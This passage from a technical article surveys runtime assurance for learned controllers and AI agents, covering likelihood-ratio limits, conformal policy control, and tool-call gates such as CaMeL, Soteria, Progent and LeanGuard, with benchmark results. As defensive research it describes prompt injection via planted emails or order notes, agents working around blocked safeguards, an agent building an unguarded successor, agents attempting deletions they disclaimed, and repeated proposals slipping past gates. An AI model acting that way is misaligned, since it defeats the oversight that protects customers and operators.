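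Kaczér and colleagues had the most success when they mixed extra safe examples into the training data. They chose examples that deliberately misaligned models predicted much less well than the original model did, and left out refusals, which had made the retrained model less coherent. This prevented most of the broad harm without blocking useful learning, although they say that no method is perfect yet.

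### Harm through the baseline's own response

A learner can also do harm by making the baseline compensate for its corrections. The cruise controller with integral action needs a throttle of 0.17 to hold its speed. If the learned component subtracts 0.05 for several minutes, the baseline gradually adds 0.05 to compensate, and the speed returns to normal. If the learned component then suddenly switches to adding 0.05, the engine receives 0.27 until the baseline readjusts. That is 0.10 too high, twice the learner's limit, because the baseline is still adding its own 0.05.

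The remedy is a worst-case calculation that includes the baseline's memory and corrections that reverse at the worst moment. Limiting how quickly the correction can change also helps, because it gives the baseline time to readjust.

Software agents can cause the same kind of failure without doing anything unusual. Suppose a trusted program empties a temporary folder every night, and an AI agent has permission to move files but not to delete them. If the agent moves a customer's records into the temporary folder, the trusted program deletes them, even though each program has done only what its designers allowed.

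A limit on the whole task's likelihood ratio covers this route because it applies to everything that follows from the agent's actions. The bound depends on how often the baseline policy would lose records this way on its own, which is hard to measure if such losses are very rare.

A check on recoverable states addresses the problem more directly because it allows an action only if the fallback can keep the system safe afterwards. This requires evidence about how the fallback behaves in states the learner can create, including ones the fallback would never reach on its own. Ebtekar and Cohen raise the same problem for their mentors, which must take over in whatever situation earlier actions have produced. In the worst case, the agent may already have built a successor without the safeguards, and a mentor that takes control of the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

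## How wide should the limit be, and can evidence widen it?

A narrower limit gives more protection when the learner is wrong but sacrifices more performance when it is right. Computer scientists have worked out this trade-off exactly for a small puzzle called the ski-rental problem.

### Renting or buying skis

A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them once for a price *b*, without knowing how long the season will last. A skier who knew the season's length would buy on the first day if it lasted at least *b* days and otherwise rent throughout. Without a forecast, the best deterministic rule is to rent until the total rent nearly equals the price and then buy, which at a price of 100 means buying on day 100. The skier then never pays more than twice what they would have paid knowing the season's length, and no deterministic rule has a better guarantee.

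Suppose a learned model now forecasts the length of the season. A skier who always follows the forecast pays the minimum when it is right, but can end up renting indefinitely when it wrongly predicts a short season. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024) gives a rule, first published in 2018, that limits the forecast's influence with a parameter λ between 0 and 1. The skier buys on day λ*b* if the forecast is for at least *b* days, and on day *b*/λ otherwise. The baseline is the rule without a forecast, and λ limits how far the forecast can move the purchase.

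With λ at 0.5 and a price of 100, the purchase moves from day 100 to day 50 or day 200. If the forecast promises a long season and is right, the skier pays 49 in rent plus 100 for the skis, when the minimum was 100. If the season instead ends on day 50, the skier has still paid 149, and renting would have cost 50. After a wrong forecast of a short season, the skier rents for 199 days and then buys, which costs 299 instead of 100. The rule therefore costs at most 1.5 times the minimum when the forecast is right and at most 3 times when it is wrong. In general,

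$$\frac{\text{cost}}{\text{minimum}} \le 1+\lambda \ \text{ (forecast right)}, \qquad \frac{\text{cost}}{\text{minimum}} \le 1+\frac{1}{\lambda} \ \text{ (forecast wrong)}$$

*Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (Wei and Zhang, 2020) and two earlier papers proved that no fixed rule can improve on this trade-off when the price *b* is large. Suppose the forecast is for a long season. To pay at most 1 + λ times the minimum if the forecast is right, the skier has to buy by about day λ*b*. If the skier buys on that day and the season ends the same day, the skier has paid about λ*b* + *b*, which is 1 + 1/λ times the λ*b* that renting would have cost.

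A skier who picks the purchase day at random, with suitable probabilities, does better on average. Wei and Zhang proved that no rule beats this version either. The table gives both for when the purchase price is large.

| λ | Fixed rule: forecast right / wrong | Random rule, on average: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 / 2 | 1.58 / 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 / 3 | 1.27 / 2.54 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 / 6 | 1.10 / 5.52 |
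| 0.1 | 1.1 / 11 | 1.05 / 10.5 |

Each further gain from a good forecast requires giving up more protection against a bad one. Lowering the limit under a correct forecast from 1.2 to 1.1 times the minimum cost saves at most a tenth of the minimum when the forecast is right and adds five times the minimum when it is wrong. The tradeoff remains even with a more informative forecast. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) considers forecasts that give a probability for every possible season length. Any rule whose extra cost grows only with the square root of *b* under a perfect forecast can have an extra cost of at least order *b* log *b* under a bad one.

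Real forecasts are usually slightly wrong, a case these two limits don't cover. In ski rental, the guarantee weakens gradually as the error grows, but in other problems it can weaken abruptly. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Benomar and Perchet, 2025) shows this for a searcher looking for a target to the left or right along a line. One optimal strategy travels at most twice the shortest distance if the forecast of the target's position is exact, and at most ten times otherwise. But the searcher turns back exactly at the predicted spot. If the target lies one step beyond it, the searcher makes a long trip in the other direction first and can travel nearly ten times the shortest distance. Going a random distance past the predicted spot fixes this, but makes the search slightly longer when the forecast is exact.

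A record of past forecasts can help to choose λ. Suppose the season always turns out as badly as the rule allows. If forecasts are right 90 percent of the time, λ = 1/3 gives the lowest average ratio, 1.6. At 99 percent accuracy, the best λ is about 0.1, and the average falls to 1.2. If forecasts are right only half the time, the best λ is 1, so the skier should ignore them. *Learning Predictions for Algorithms with Predictions* (2022) describes how to tune λ over a series of seasons and bounds the expected regret, which is the extra cost compared with the best choice in hindsight.

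Ski rental is an unusually easy case because the skier knows what every mistake costs. With an AI system, engineers often also have to estimate from data how much harm a mistake would do.

### Setting the limit from data

Quantilizers and similar designs cap the likelihood ratio between the new policy and the trusted one, but a person has to pick the cap. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, calculate it from the trusted policy's record. The user states only how much harm is acceptable on average, for example a rule violation in at most 10 percent of actions. The method then has five steps:

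1. Run the safe policy and record each action and the loss it caused, such as 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Use some of the data to train an optimised policy and keep the rest for calibration.
2. Choose a very small number β. Cap the optimised policy's probability for each action at β times the safe policy's, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. Estimate the capped policy's average loss from the calibration data. An action that is three times as probable under the capped policy as it was when recorded counts three times. Then add one imaginary action with the largest possible loss and the largest weight.
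4. Raise β in small steps until the estimate first exceeds the user's tolerance, and keep the last β that passed.
5. To act, draw an action from the optimised policy and accept it with a probability of β times the safe policy's probability divided by the optimised policy's, or always if that number is above 1. After a rejection, draw again.

The last step, rejection sampling, produces exactly the capped policy without adding up the probabilities of all possible actions. When β is small, most draws from the optimised policy would be rejected, so the software draws from the safe policy instead and adjusts the acceptance rule.

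The search starts with the narrowest limit and tries wider ones until one fails. An engineer who instead tested many limits and picked the widest that looked safe would tend to pick one whose risk the data happened to understate. Because the search stops at the first failure, a lucky estimate for a wider limit can't justify using it.

#### How much evidence widens the limit

Suppose the safe policy takes a routine action 90 percent of the time and a bold one 10 percent of the time, while the optimised policy does the reverse. Among 100 recorded actions, 1 of the 90 routine ones and 2 of the 10 bold ones broke the rule. With a tolerance of 10 percent, the method lets the bold action's share rise from 10 to about 32 percent. With the same policies and violation rates, a thousand recorded actions would raise that limit to 45 percent, and unlimited data would raise it to 47 percent, so more evidence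 is enough to widen the limit.

The likelihood ratio can exceed β because of the rescaling in step 2. With 100 recorded actions, β is about 0.47, but the bold action ends up 3.2 times as probable as under the safe policy.

When the record contains no harm, the whole estimate comes from the imaginary action, and the largest ratio the method allows is roughly the tolerance multiplied by the number of recorded actions. At a tolerance of 1 percent, a thousand clean actions allow a ratio of about 10. At a tolerance of one in a million, a ratio of 100 would require about 100 million clean actions. Evidence can therefore widen the limit quickly for common, mild failures, but there is seldom enough of it to do so for rare catastrophes.

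#### The guarantee

Prinster and colleagues prove that

$$\text{expected loss} \le \alpha + \max(\alpha,\ B-\alpha)\,\delta$$

Here α is the tolerance, *B* is the largest possible loss, and δ is the average relative change in the chosen limit when one calibration record replaces another. With α = 0.1 and *B* = 1, a δ of 5 percent raises the bound from 10 to 14.5 percent. The proof does not depend on how the optimised policy was trained.

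It assumes that the safe policy's own average loss is within the tolerance, and that a limit passing the test exists. Every action one policy can take must also be possible under the others. If the safe policy never takes some action, its record contains no data on what that action does. The situations must also come from the same distribution during calibration and use. This assumption fails if, for example, a medical chatbot starts to receive questions about a new disease.

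The guarantee also holds only on average, over situations and possible sets of calibration data. With a tolerance of 10 percent, a chatbot could meet the guarantee and still mislead the same tenth of its users every time. Prinster and colleagues say that an average is less informative for individual decisions.

The software also departs from the theorem, which requires weights that account for every order in which past data could have arrived. Computing these is impractical, so the software treats all past policies as one mixture and estimates the largest weight from a sample. If the sample misses an action with a much larger weight, the risk estimate will be too low.

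#### Three experiments

The first experiment used answers to medical questions from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which another model had split into separate claims. The software deleted claims whose confidence score was below a threshold, and the loss was the share of false claims among those it kept. Averaged over 25 random splits of the data, the loss was at or below the target for every target tested, and the method kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives. But the experiment tested only the statistical technique, because it adjusted the confidence threshold, not a limit on a policy.

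In the second experiment, a learner chose which data to collect next about robot arm motion, aerofoil noise and healthcare use. The researchers marked unusual records as forbidden. With a tolerance of 20 percent, the method kept violations at the target while the learner's predictions improved. On some datasets, the limited learner predicted better than the unlimited one.

The third experiment most resembles the use of a language model. A small model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a test built to resemble the design of biological molecules. Many possible sequences were invalid under the test's rules. Without a limit, the share of invalid proposals soon exceeded 80 percent. Moderate limits, with tolerances above 60 percent, gave slightly better final results than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on invalid sequences.

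So a limit can improve performance even by the learner's own measure, as moderate limits did for robots that had to place pegs precisely. But a policy that is allowed to fail 60 percent of the time is acceptable only because an invalid sequence in a simulation hurts nobody. Another test on a two-dimensional search problem used a tolerance of 40 percent. None of the experiments shows how the method behaves at the failure rates people would accept when failures could cause serious harm.

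### More authority where the learner has more data

One limit for all situations ignores the fact that a learner usually knows some of them much better than others. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, blend a safe controller with a learned one, using a weight *w* that depends on the state:

$$\text{action} = w(s)\,\text{safe}(s) + \big(1-w(s)\big)\,\text{learned}(s)$$

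The safe controller plans several steps ahead with an approximate model of the system and rejects plans that break the safety constraints. Its weight, *w*, starts close to 1 everywhere. If the safe controller proposes 2 units of insulin and the learner proposes 6, the patient receives 2.2 units at a weight of 0.95, and 4 units if the weight later falls to 0.5.

A separate network adjusts *w* to maximize reward, as estimated by the learner. It does not count visits to each state, but common states influence it more because they appear more often in its training data. The weight in rare states tends to stay near its starting value, although a network that learns to rely on the learner in common states may also do so in rare ones. The Stability Alignment Gate for robots also varied the learner's authority, but raised it when performance fell.

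Tian and colleagues tested the design in simulation on two models of blood sugar, a chemical reactor and a pole balanced on a cart. Even when parameters in the safe controller's model were off by more than 60 percent, the system stayed safe during training and earned rewards competitive with those of a learner that ignored safety. This is encouraging for cases such as a new patient, where no trial run is possible, but the result depends on a safe controller that can tolerate such a poor model.

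The accompanying theorem offers much less. It bounds the difference in total reward between the blend and the safe controller by (1 − *w*) times the distance between the two proposed actions, times a constant that grows with the number of states. For a system with 100 states, a discount factor of 0.99 (which makes rewards 100 steps away count about a third as much as immediate ones) and all other constants equal to 1, the constant is a million, but total rewards in that system can't differ by more than 200 anyway. The theorem also concerns reward, which may not reflect how often the system becomes unsafe.

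Blending two safe actions can produce an unsafe one. If the safe controller would steer left around an obstacle and the learner would steer right, an equal blend drives straight into it. The limit is also temporary by design. Tian and colleagues prove that if the learner reaches the best possible policy, the best weight on the safe controller is zero, which leaves the system with no protection except the learner's competence.

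### When each corrected policy becomes the next baseline

If designers adopt a successfully corrected policy as the new baseline and allow another correction of the same size, the policy can move beyond the original limit. With a likelihood ratio limit of 10 per round, five rounds allow a total ratio of 100,000, so a harm that the first baseline produced once in a million tasks could occur in one task in ten. Additive corrections also accumulate: if a cruise controller may add 0.05 to the throttle and its baseline absorbs the full amount in each of five rounds, the throttle setting ends up 0.25 above where it started.

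Testing between rounds helps, but it detects the drift late. The table shows the worst case allowed after each round and the chance that 1,000 independent test tasks would reveal nothing.

| Rounds completed | Worst harm rate allowed | Chance of 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 99% |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 90% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 37% |
| 4 | 1 in 100 | 0.004% |
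| 5 | 1 in 10 | Almost zero |

The tests would almost certainly stop the process after the fourth round, but a hundredfold increase in harm would pass them nine times out of ten.

Conformal policy control can also use a moving baseline. Prinster and colleagues allow the likelihood ratio to be measured against either the original safe policy or the previous round's capped policy. Each round rechecks the average loss, so a harm that shows up in the data can't keep growing unnoticed. The recheck adds little for a harm too rare to appear in the data, and the original policy is the better reference in that case.

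### Merging a lasting correction

A lasting fault is one good reason to move the baseline. A robot with a permanently weak motor, for example, needs the same correction at every step, which uses up an allowance meant for new problems. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* addresses this with two sets of learned weights. The fast set responds to passing disturbances and gradually loses what it learned, while the slow set accumulates whatever persists. In this design, a correction that stays large for a long time counts as a sign that the baseline no longer fits the robot.

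The researchers merge the correction into the baseline offline. They let the correction settle, record its inputs and outputs, and fit a fixed linear formula that reproduces the outputs from the inputs. This formula then runs alongside the old policy as part of the new baseline, and the learning component can return to zero. For lasting faults in a simulated running robot, the fixed formula matched or beat continued learning wherever the correction had settled into a consistent pattern.

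That test was narrow. The researchers fitted a separate formula for each type and severity of fault, because a joint fit was unstable, and tested each formula only on the fault it came from. They also switched off the learning part during the test, so they did not examine adding a second correction to the merged one, which is the purpose of merging. They give no formal guarantee of stability.

A merged correction can also remain after the fault that prompted it is gone. In the original design, the correction fades after a fault disappears because the robot's performance recovers. The merged formula is fixed, so if a technician repairs the motor, the robot keeps compensating for the old weakness until someone removes the formula.

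Engineers would therefore have to verify the merged policy acting alone, both with the fault and without it. A proof about the old policy does not apply to the merged one, which issues different commands in the same states. Engineers would also have to recalculate how much room the new baseline leaves for correction. In the earlier one-variable system, a correction of up to 0.1 kept the state within its permitted range. If a merged correction pushes steadily outwards by 0.1, it uses all of that room, so the next limit has to be zero. A merged correction that cancels a lasting disturbance could instead leave more room than before.

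Where the evidence is statistical, the new baseline needs fresh data. By the 3/*n* rule, showing with 95 percent confidence that it causes harm at most once in a million tasks takes about three million tasks without harm. Designers who can't collect that much data can still merge the correction if they keep the original policy as the fallback and measure every later limit from it. A total likelihood ratio of 10 would then have to cover all five rounds, allowing an average factor of about 1.58 per round.

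## What plays the part of the verified baseline for an AI agent?

An AI agent that issues refunds or manages a company's files has no fallback as obvious as a car braking or an insulin pump switching itself off. It acts through tool calls, structured requests to other software such as "refund order 123 to the card on file". Developers use or propose four things as the trusted part of such a system.

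| Trusted part | What the evidence covers | What the agent may still decide | Usual fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed workflow | The order of the steps and the conditions for taking them | The content of certain steps | Another branch of the workflow, or a refusal |
| Permission rules for tool calls | Whether each call obeys the rules | Any sequence of permitted calls | An error message, a person's decision, or a stop |
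| An older, better understood model | The model's past behaviour | Anything within a fixed distance of the older model | The older model takes over |
| Doing nothing, or asking a person | That nothing happens without approval | What to propose | Waiting |

### Fixed workflows

In a fixed workflow, ordinary software determines which steps run and in what order. The model only carries out certain steps, such as summarising a complaint or sorting it into a category. Engineers can test the order of the steps, or prove it correct, without understanding the model, but the workflow handles only the cases its designers foresaw.

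Newer designs let a model write a workflow for each task before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. This protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page the agent reads. In CaMeL, described in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), one model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that contains every tool call. A second model reads the emails and web pages but has no tools. A malicious email can influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a step. The program may still be wrong, because nobody proves that it does what the user wanted.

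Peters-Gill and colleagues tested an extended version for teams of agents, and attack success fell from 12.9 percent to zero. The protected teams completed fewer tasks, but the loss tended to be smaller for more capable models and was modest for the strongest ones.

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) also checks the plan. A model writes the plan in a restricted language, and an automatic verifier tests whether every call meets its tool's stated conditions, whether the plan can get stuck, and whether every path through it obeys the company's rules. For example, an airline might require its agent, before cancelling a reservation, to check that none of the reservation's flights has been flown. The verifier would reject a plan that lacked this check before the agent called any tool. If no plan passes within eight retries, Soteria uses the best partly verified one.

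By default, the plan is only a guide. The agent may choose other calls, but a gate blocks any that would break a rule. A blocked agent can then look up the plan's next step. A strict mode allows only the steps in the plan.

The table shows results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model tested. The airline and retail tasks come from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations with written company policies. Toolathlon consists of long tasks with files and documents.

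| Tasks | Completed without a guard | Completed without a guard or a violation | Completed with Soteria | Cost per task, without and with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% | $0.32 / $0.80 |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37 / $0.64 |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97 / $0.43 |

On the customer-service tasks, the agent became more useful and better at following the rules, but it cost up to two and a half times as much. On Toolathlon, it completed fewer tasks than the unguarded agent, unless tasks completed by breaking a rule count as failures. The abstract's conclusion that safety and utility "need not be traded off" is therefore too general.

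No rule violations occurred with Soteria, but this result was nearly guaranteed because the gate enforced the same rules that the researchers used to count violations. Verifying the plans contributed little. On the airline tasks with two smaller models, verification alone reduced violations from 13 to 10 and from 27 to 24, and they fell to zero only when the gate was added.

### Permission rules

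A gate can also work without a plan, by checking every tool call against a set of permission rules. In *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025), a language model writes these rules for each task and updates them as the agent learns more. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent is only allowed to search for that email. The to-do list turns out to require reading other emails and posting a summary on Slack, so the model proposes allowing those tools too. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the model proposes allowing messages only to that name.

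A conventional program then compares the old and new rules. If the new rules allow nothing that the old ones refused, they take effect at once. Any expansion needs approval, either from a person or through a setting the user has chosen. So if a malicious email tricks the model into proposing a rule that allows it to forward the whole inbox, that rule can't take effect without approval. When Progent refuses a call, it can end the task, ask the user, or return an error message so that the agent tries something else.

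On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9 to 1.0 percent without a notable loss of completed tasks. The experimenters approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. When a careful person reviewed the rules, attack success fell to zero. Only 6 percent of updates were expansions, so reviewing them should be manageable.

These figures exclude two attacks that steered the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because booking a hotel was part of the task and no permission rule could block the attacks without also blocking legitimate bookings. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the guarantees depend on complete and correct rules, and that people easily make mistakes when writing rules by hand.

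### LeanGuard

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, write the rules in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs. The agent proposes ordinary tool calls and never writes rules or proofs itself. Each call goes through these steps:

1. LeanGuard intercepts the call before it reaches the tool.
2. A trusted program, the adapter, takes a snapshot of the company's database and collects the facts that the rules need.
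3. The gate evaluates the rules, using those facts and a log of earlier events.
4. If the gate admits the call, LeanGuard records it and then runs the tool. If the gate refuses it, the agent learns which rules failed and gets a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation.

Text that a tool returns never counts as evidence. If an attacker plants the note "the customer has already approved this" in an order, it has no effect on the gate. A real confirmation applies to one exact action and works once, so a customer's approval of one exchange can't authorise a different one.

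The rules come in three kinds. A permit places an action in an allowed class. A requirement is a condition that must also hold, for example that the order belongs to this customer. A prohibition blocks an action whatever else is true. Rules can refer to the past, so a requirement can demand that the agent looked up a flight before cancelling it. The gate combines them as follows:

$$\text{allow} \iff \text{some permit holds} \;\land\; \text{all requirements hold} \;\land\; \text{no prohibition holds} \;\land\; \text{no check ends in an error}$$

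The last condition makes the gate refuse a call when data is missing. Otherwise the rule "refuse if the account is frozen" might let a call through because the account's status was unavailable.

The soundness theorem states that whenever the program returns "allow", the call satisfies the rules under a separate mathematical definition of their meaning. Lean checks the proof once, when the developers build the rules, so checking adds no delay to calls. If the adapter reports the database correctly and every call that matters passes through the gate, the agent can't do anything the rules forbid. The theorem doesn't show that the rules are right. For τ²-bench, a model drafted 45 rules for 43 tools from the written company policies, and the researchers corrected the rules by hand.

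LeanGuard can also search for a permitted version of a refused call. If an agent tries to refund an order to the wrong card, the search may find that a refund to the original payment method is allowed, and LeanGuard then returns that call with a proof. The proof shows only that the call is permitted, so a person has to define beforehand which changes still respect the customer's intent.

In a replay of 1,613 refusals, 252 came from wrong details in the call. The search repaired 88 of those, typically in two milliseconds. The other refused calls either needed something else, such as a different tool, an earlier step or the customer's approval, or shouldn't have been made. The agents didn't receive these repairs during the experiment, so nobody knows how much they would help.

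#### Harm and usefulness

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on τ²-bench and DTap, a prompt-injection benchmark. In a direct attack, the malicious instruction is in the user's message, while in an indirect attack it is hidden in content the agent reads.

| Measure | Without a guard | With LeanGuard and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench: conversations in which a forbidden call changed data | 28 of 1,390 | 0 |
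| τ²-bench: tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| DTap: direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| DTap: indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| DTap: harmless tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The loss of 1.8 points on τ²-bench could be chance, though the data also fit a loss of four or five points. It came entirely from the retail tasks, where completion fell from 73.9 to 66.0 percent. Part of this drop may be due to a rule that let the agent modify each order only once, which was stricter than the benchmark's own policy. Feedback about refused calls seems to have helped. When agents learned only that a call had not run, they completed 68.9 percent of tasks and often repeated the call.

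The far larger loss on DTap came from how the researchers set up the permissions. On τ²-bench, the rules permitted the changes that the tasks needed, and a simulated customer could confirm them. On DTap, the agents could read records but not change anything, and nobody could approve an exception, so they couldn't book a trip, place a trade or send an email.

Of the 1,918 harmless tasks that agents completed only without the guard, 992 were medical tasks that failed with it because the agent couldn't register the patient. Another 810 needed some other change that nobody had authorised. In telecom, harmless tasks rarely required any change, and agents completed 75.1 percent of them without the guard and 75.3 percent with it. The success rate of direct attacks in telecom fell from 55.1 percent without the guard to 2.4 percent with it.

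Checking calls therefore interferes little with an agent's work when the rules fit that work, while withholding permissions interferes with it a lot. But the DTap figures don't measure how well LeanGuard would protect an agent that has permission to make changes. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that the read-only setting overstates the protection.

The LeanGuard paper lists several other limitations. The rules cover only the part of each company policy that a gate on tool calls can enforce, and the proofs would not reveal a mistake in translating that part into rules. The theorem also doesn't cover the step that turns a conversation into a record of the customer's consent. In the τ²-bench tests, another language model stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly. LeanGuard can't prevent harm in the text of a reply, which is where the remaining successful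 attacks on DTap caused harm. All the tests used English, simulated users and models from a single family.

On the same τ²-bench tasks, Progent reduced completion to 66.9 percent and did not significantly change the number of forbidden calls. Progent's rules are meant to stop attacks, but the researchers measured violations of LeanGuard's rules, so this isn't a fair test of Progent's security. The drop in completion does suggest that rules a model writes for each task can reduce completion more than rules people have reviewed.

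### An older model

An older model can be the reference in designs that limit likelihood ratios, and it can take over when a gate refuses a newer model's action. It can then finish the job, which stopping the agent would not do. But calling an older model "better understood" often means only that it has a longer record of use, and that record covers only the kinds of task it has handled. When it takes over, it may have to continue a half-finished job that it would never have started.

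The record doesn't carry over to a successor model either. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that when developers replace the model inside an agent, they have to re-estimate how reliable the agent's safety layers are from new runs.

Older models aren't necessarily safer. In the unguarded DTap tests, direct attacks succeeded 47 to 74 percent of the time against the four Qwen3.5 models and 40 percent against the newer Qwen3.8. The newer model was also the largest, so the difference could come from size rather than age. Of the four older models, the smallest resisted attacks best, but it completed only 20 percent of harmless tasks, so it may have been unable to carry out the attackers' instructions.

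### Asking a person

An agent that does nothing without approval is easy to verify, but its safety depends on the person who approves its actions. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging the advice that language models give to industrial plant operators, counts "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as valid actions. A model that can't identify a fault but recommends holding can therefore do better than one that identifies the fault correctly but recommends something dangerous. The framework distinguishes agents that may only advise, agents that may propose changes for approval, and agents that may act within fixed bounds. An agent's authority can shrink when its evidence gets worse, but the agent can't gain authority by claiming to need it.

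People are also slow and sometimes absent. In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) proposes that human review should count as a fallback only if a qualified person can respond before a deadline. If nobody can, the system must wait or stop, and never treat silence as approval. This rule is sensible for a draft medication order, but it depends on waiting being safe.

### When stopping is not safe

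Stopping a task halfway can be worse than finishing it or never starting. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that looks up a customer, issues a refund, and then fails to send the confirmation email. If the agent stops there, the customer never learns about the refund. If it starts over, it may issue the refund twice.

A data migration can go wrong in the same way. Suppose an agent is moving 100,000 customer records from an old database to a new one, and a gate refuses a call after 60,000 records have moved. The gate may have permitted every earlier call, but the old database now lacks 60,000 customers and the new one lacks 40,000, so any program that reads only one of them will miss tens of thousands.

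Retrying an action is often unsafe too. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a retry is safe only if there is evidence that the first attempt did not happen, repeating the action has no further effect, or the receiver discards duplicates. LeanGuard records a single-use action before it runs. If the connection then fails and nobody knows whether the refund went through, the action stays blocked. This prevents a double payment, but the customer may get no refund until a person investigates.

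Some designs undo what the agent has done. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes sagas, a database technique that splits a long job into small transactions and gives each one a compensating action to run if a later step fails. SagaLLM applies this idea to agents, but it relies partly on prompting a language model, so the fallback can make the same kinds of mistake as the agent. Another system, STRATUS, has an undo agent that keeps a list of executed actions. *POLAR* (2026) objects that in such designs people can inspect the recovery path only after the agent has acted.

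Compensation can also fail. A bank may refuse to reverse a payment, and no action can make someone forget an email they have read. Few agent designs support even imperfect rollback. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Rollback is demanding, according to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), because the system has to save the agent's state at checkpoints and every tool that changes something has to provide a way to reverse the change.

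Postponing the irreversible step is safer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists the system Cordon, which makes changes in a shadow copy and keeps outgoing messages in an outbox until a check approves the whole task. In the migration, the agent would copy the records and leave the old database in use until all 100,000 had arrived. It could then stop safely at any point before the switch to the new database. A payment to an outside company can't be made in a shadow copy first.

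After a failure, an agent may also find a workaround that skips a safeguard. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) therefore attaches requirements to the effect of an action rather than to a particular tool. For example, an upload needs a successful scan and valid authorisation whichever route the agent takes.

### Does runtime assurance carry over to agents?

Runtime assurance is the general name for designs that, like Simplex, pair a trusted check with a fallback. Its strongest supporters apply it to agents whose work can be checked against physics. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) use learned models to propose actions in fields such as aircraft simulation and orbital collision avoidance. Software checks each consequential action against hard limits, and a validated physics calculation determines the final decision. In their view, language models have no place in automating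 consequential safety decisions.

Bensalem and colleagues want to extend the pattern to agents in general, with separate layers for the user's intent, the state of the surroundings and the physical action. If each layer has a 99 percent chance of working, all three have at least a 97 percent chance of working together, even when their failures are related. But the researchers say standard statistics can't establish the 99 percent, because each step of an agent's run depends on the steps before it. They also concede that methods for correcting a learner's unsafe actions require a model of how actions change the safety of the situation, an assumption that "LLM agent environments structurally violate". They acknowledge, too, that a sufficiently cautious layer could block everything.

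Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, recorded agents that said they would not delete a patient's record and then tried to delete it. They propose a Simplex-style interceptor, which they tested only by replaying recorded failures. They write that adapting such methods to controllers driven by language remains an open question. Misra and colleagues likewise say that they adopted the separation between the model and the check, but that their framework lacks the formal guarantees.

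The sceptics' first objection, that nobody can write a complete specification for open-ended work, seems too pessimistic for customer service. He and colleagues needed only a few hours per benchmark to write and check their rules, and LeanGuard's rules for three businesses fit into 583 lines. The objection is much stronger for general computer use, where agents can use shell commands, text commands that can do almost anything on a computer. On DTap, LeanGuard refused 2,728 of these commands because it could not determine what they would do.

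Generic rules are a poor substitute. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study in which generic formal obligations raised an alarm in 29.3 percent of harmless runs. Specific checks can miss faults. Zabolotnii tested a set of mandatory gates for a coding agent on cases that another company's model had written without seeing the gates. The gates let through 35 of the 79 cases that contained a fault. No combination of the checks would have caught these faults, because none of the checks tested for them.

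The second objection, that agents lack recoverable states, is harder to answer. The Simplex proof requires that the fallback can keep the system safe after every action the gate admits. LeanGuard's theorem shows that each admitted call obeys the rules, but not that the agent can safely stop afterwards, so an agent could obey the rules on every call and still leave the migration half-finished. Soteria comes closer, because its verifier checks that a plan can't get stuck and that every successful path includes the required follow-up steps, such as reading a file back after writing it. But this check assumes that every tool behaves as described, and an agent in the default mode may leave the plan.

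## What gets past a check on an agent's actions?

When a gate refuses an action, an AI agent usually tries another one, and many agents generate several candidates from the start. Each additional proposal is another chance for the gate to make a mistake. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a gate that tests each proposal separately and admits 5 percent of bad ones. If the errors are independent, an agent that submits ten bad proposals has a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>) of getting at least one through. With 50 bad proposals, the chance is 92 percent. This can happen through ordinary retrying, even if the agent isn't hostile.

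How much retrying raises the chance of a wrong admission depends on how the test's errors are related. If the test wrongly admits either every bad proposal or none, retrying doesn't raise the chance at all. If its errors never occur together, 20 bad proposals guarantee a wrong admission.

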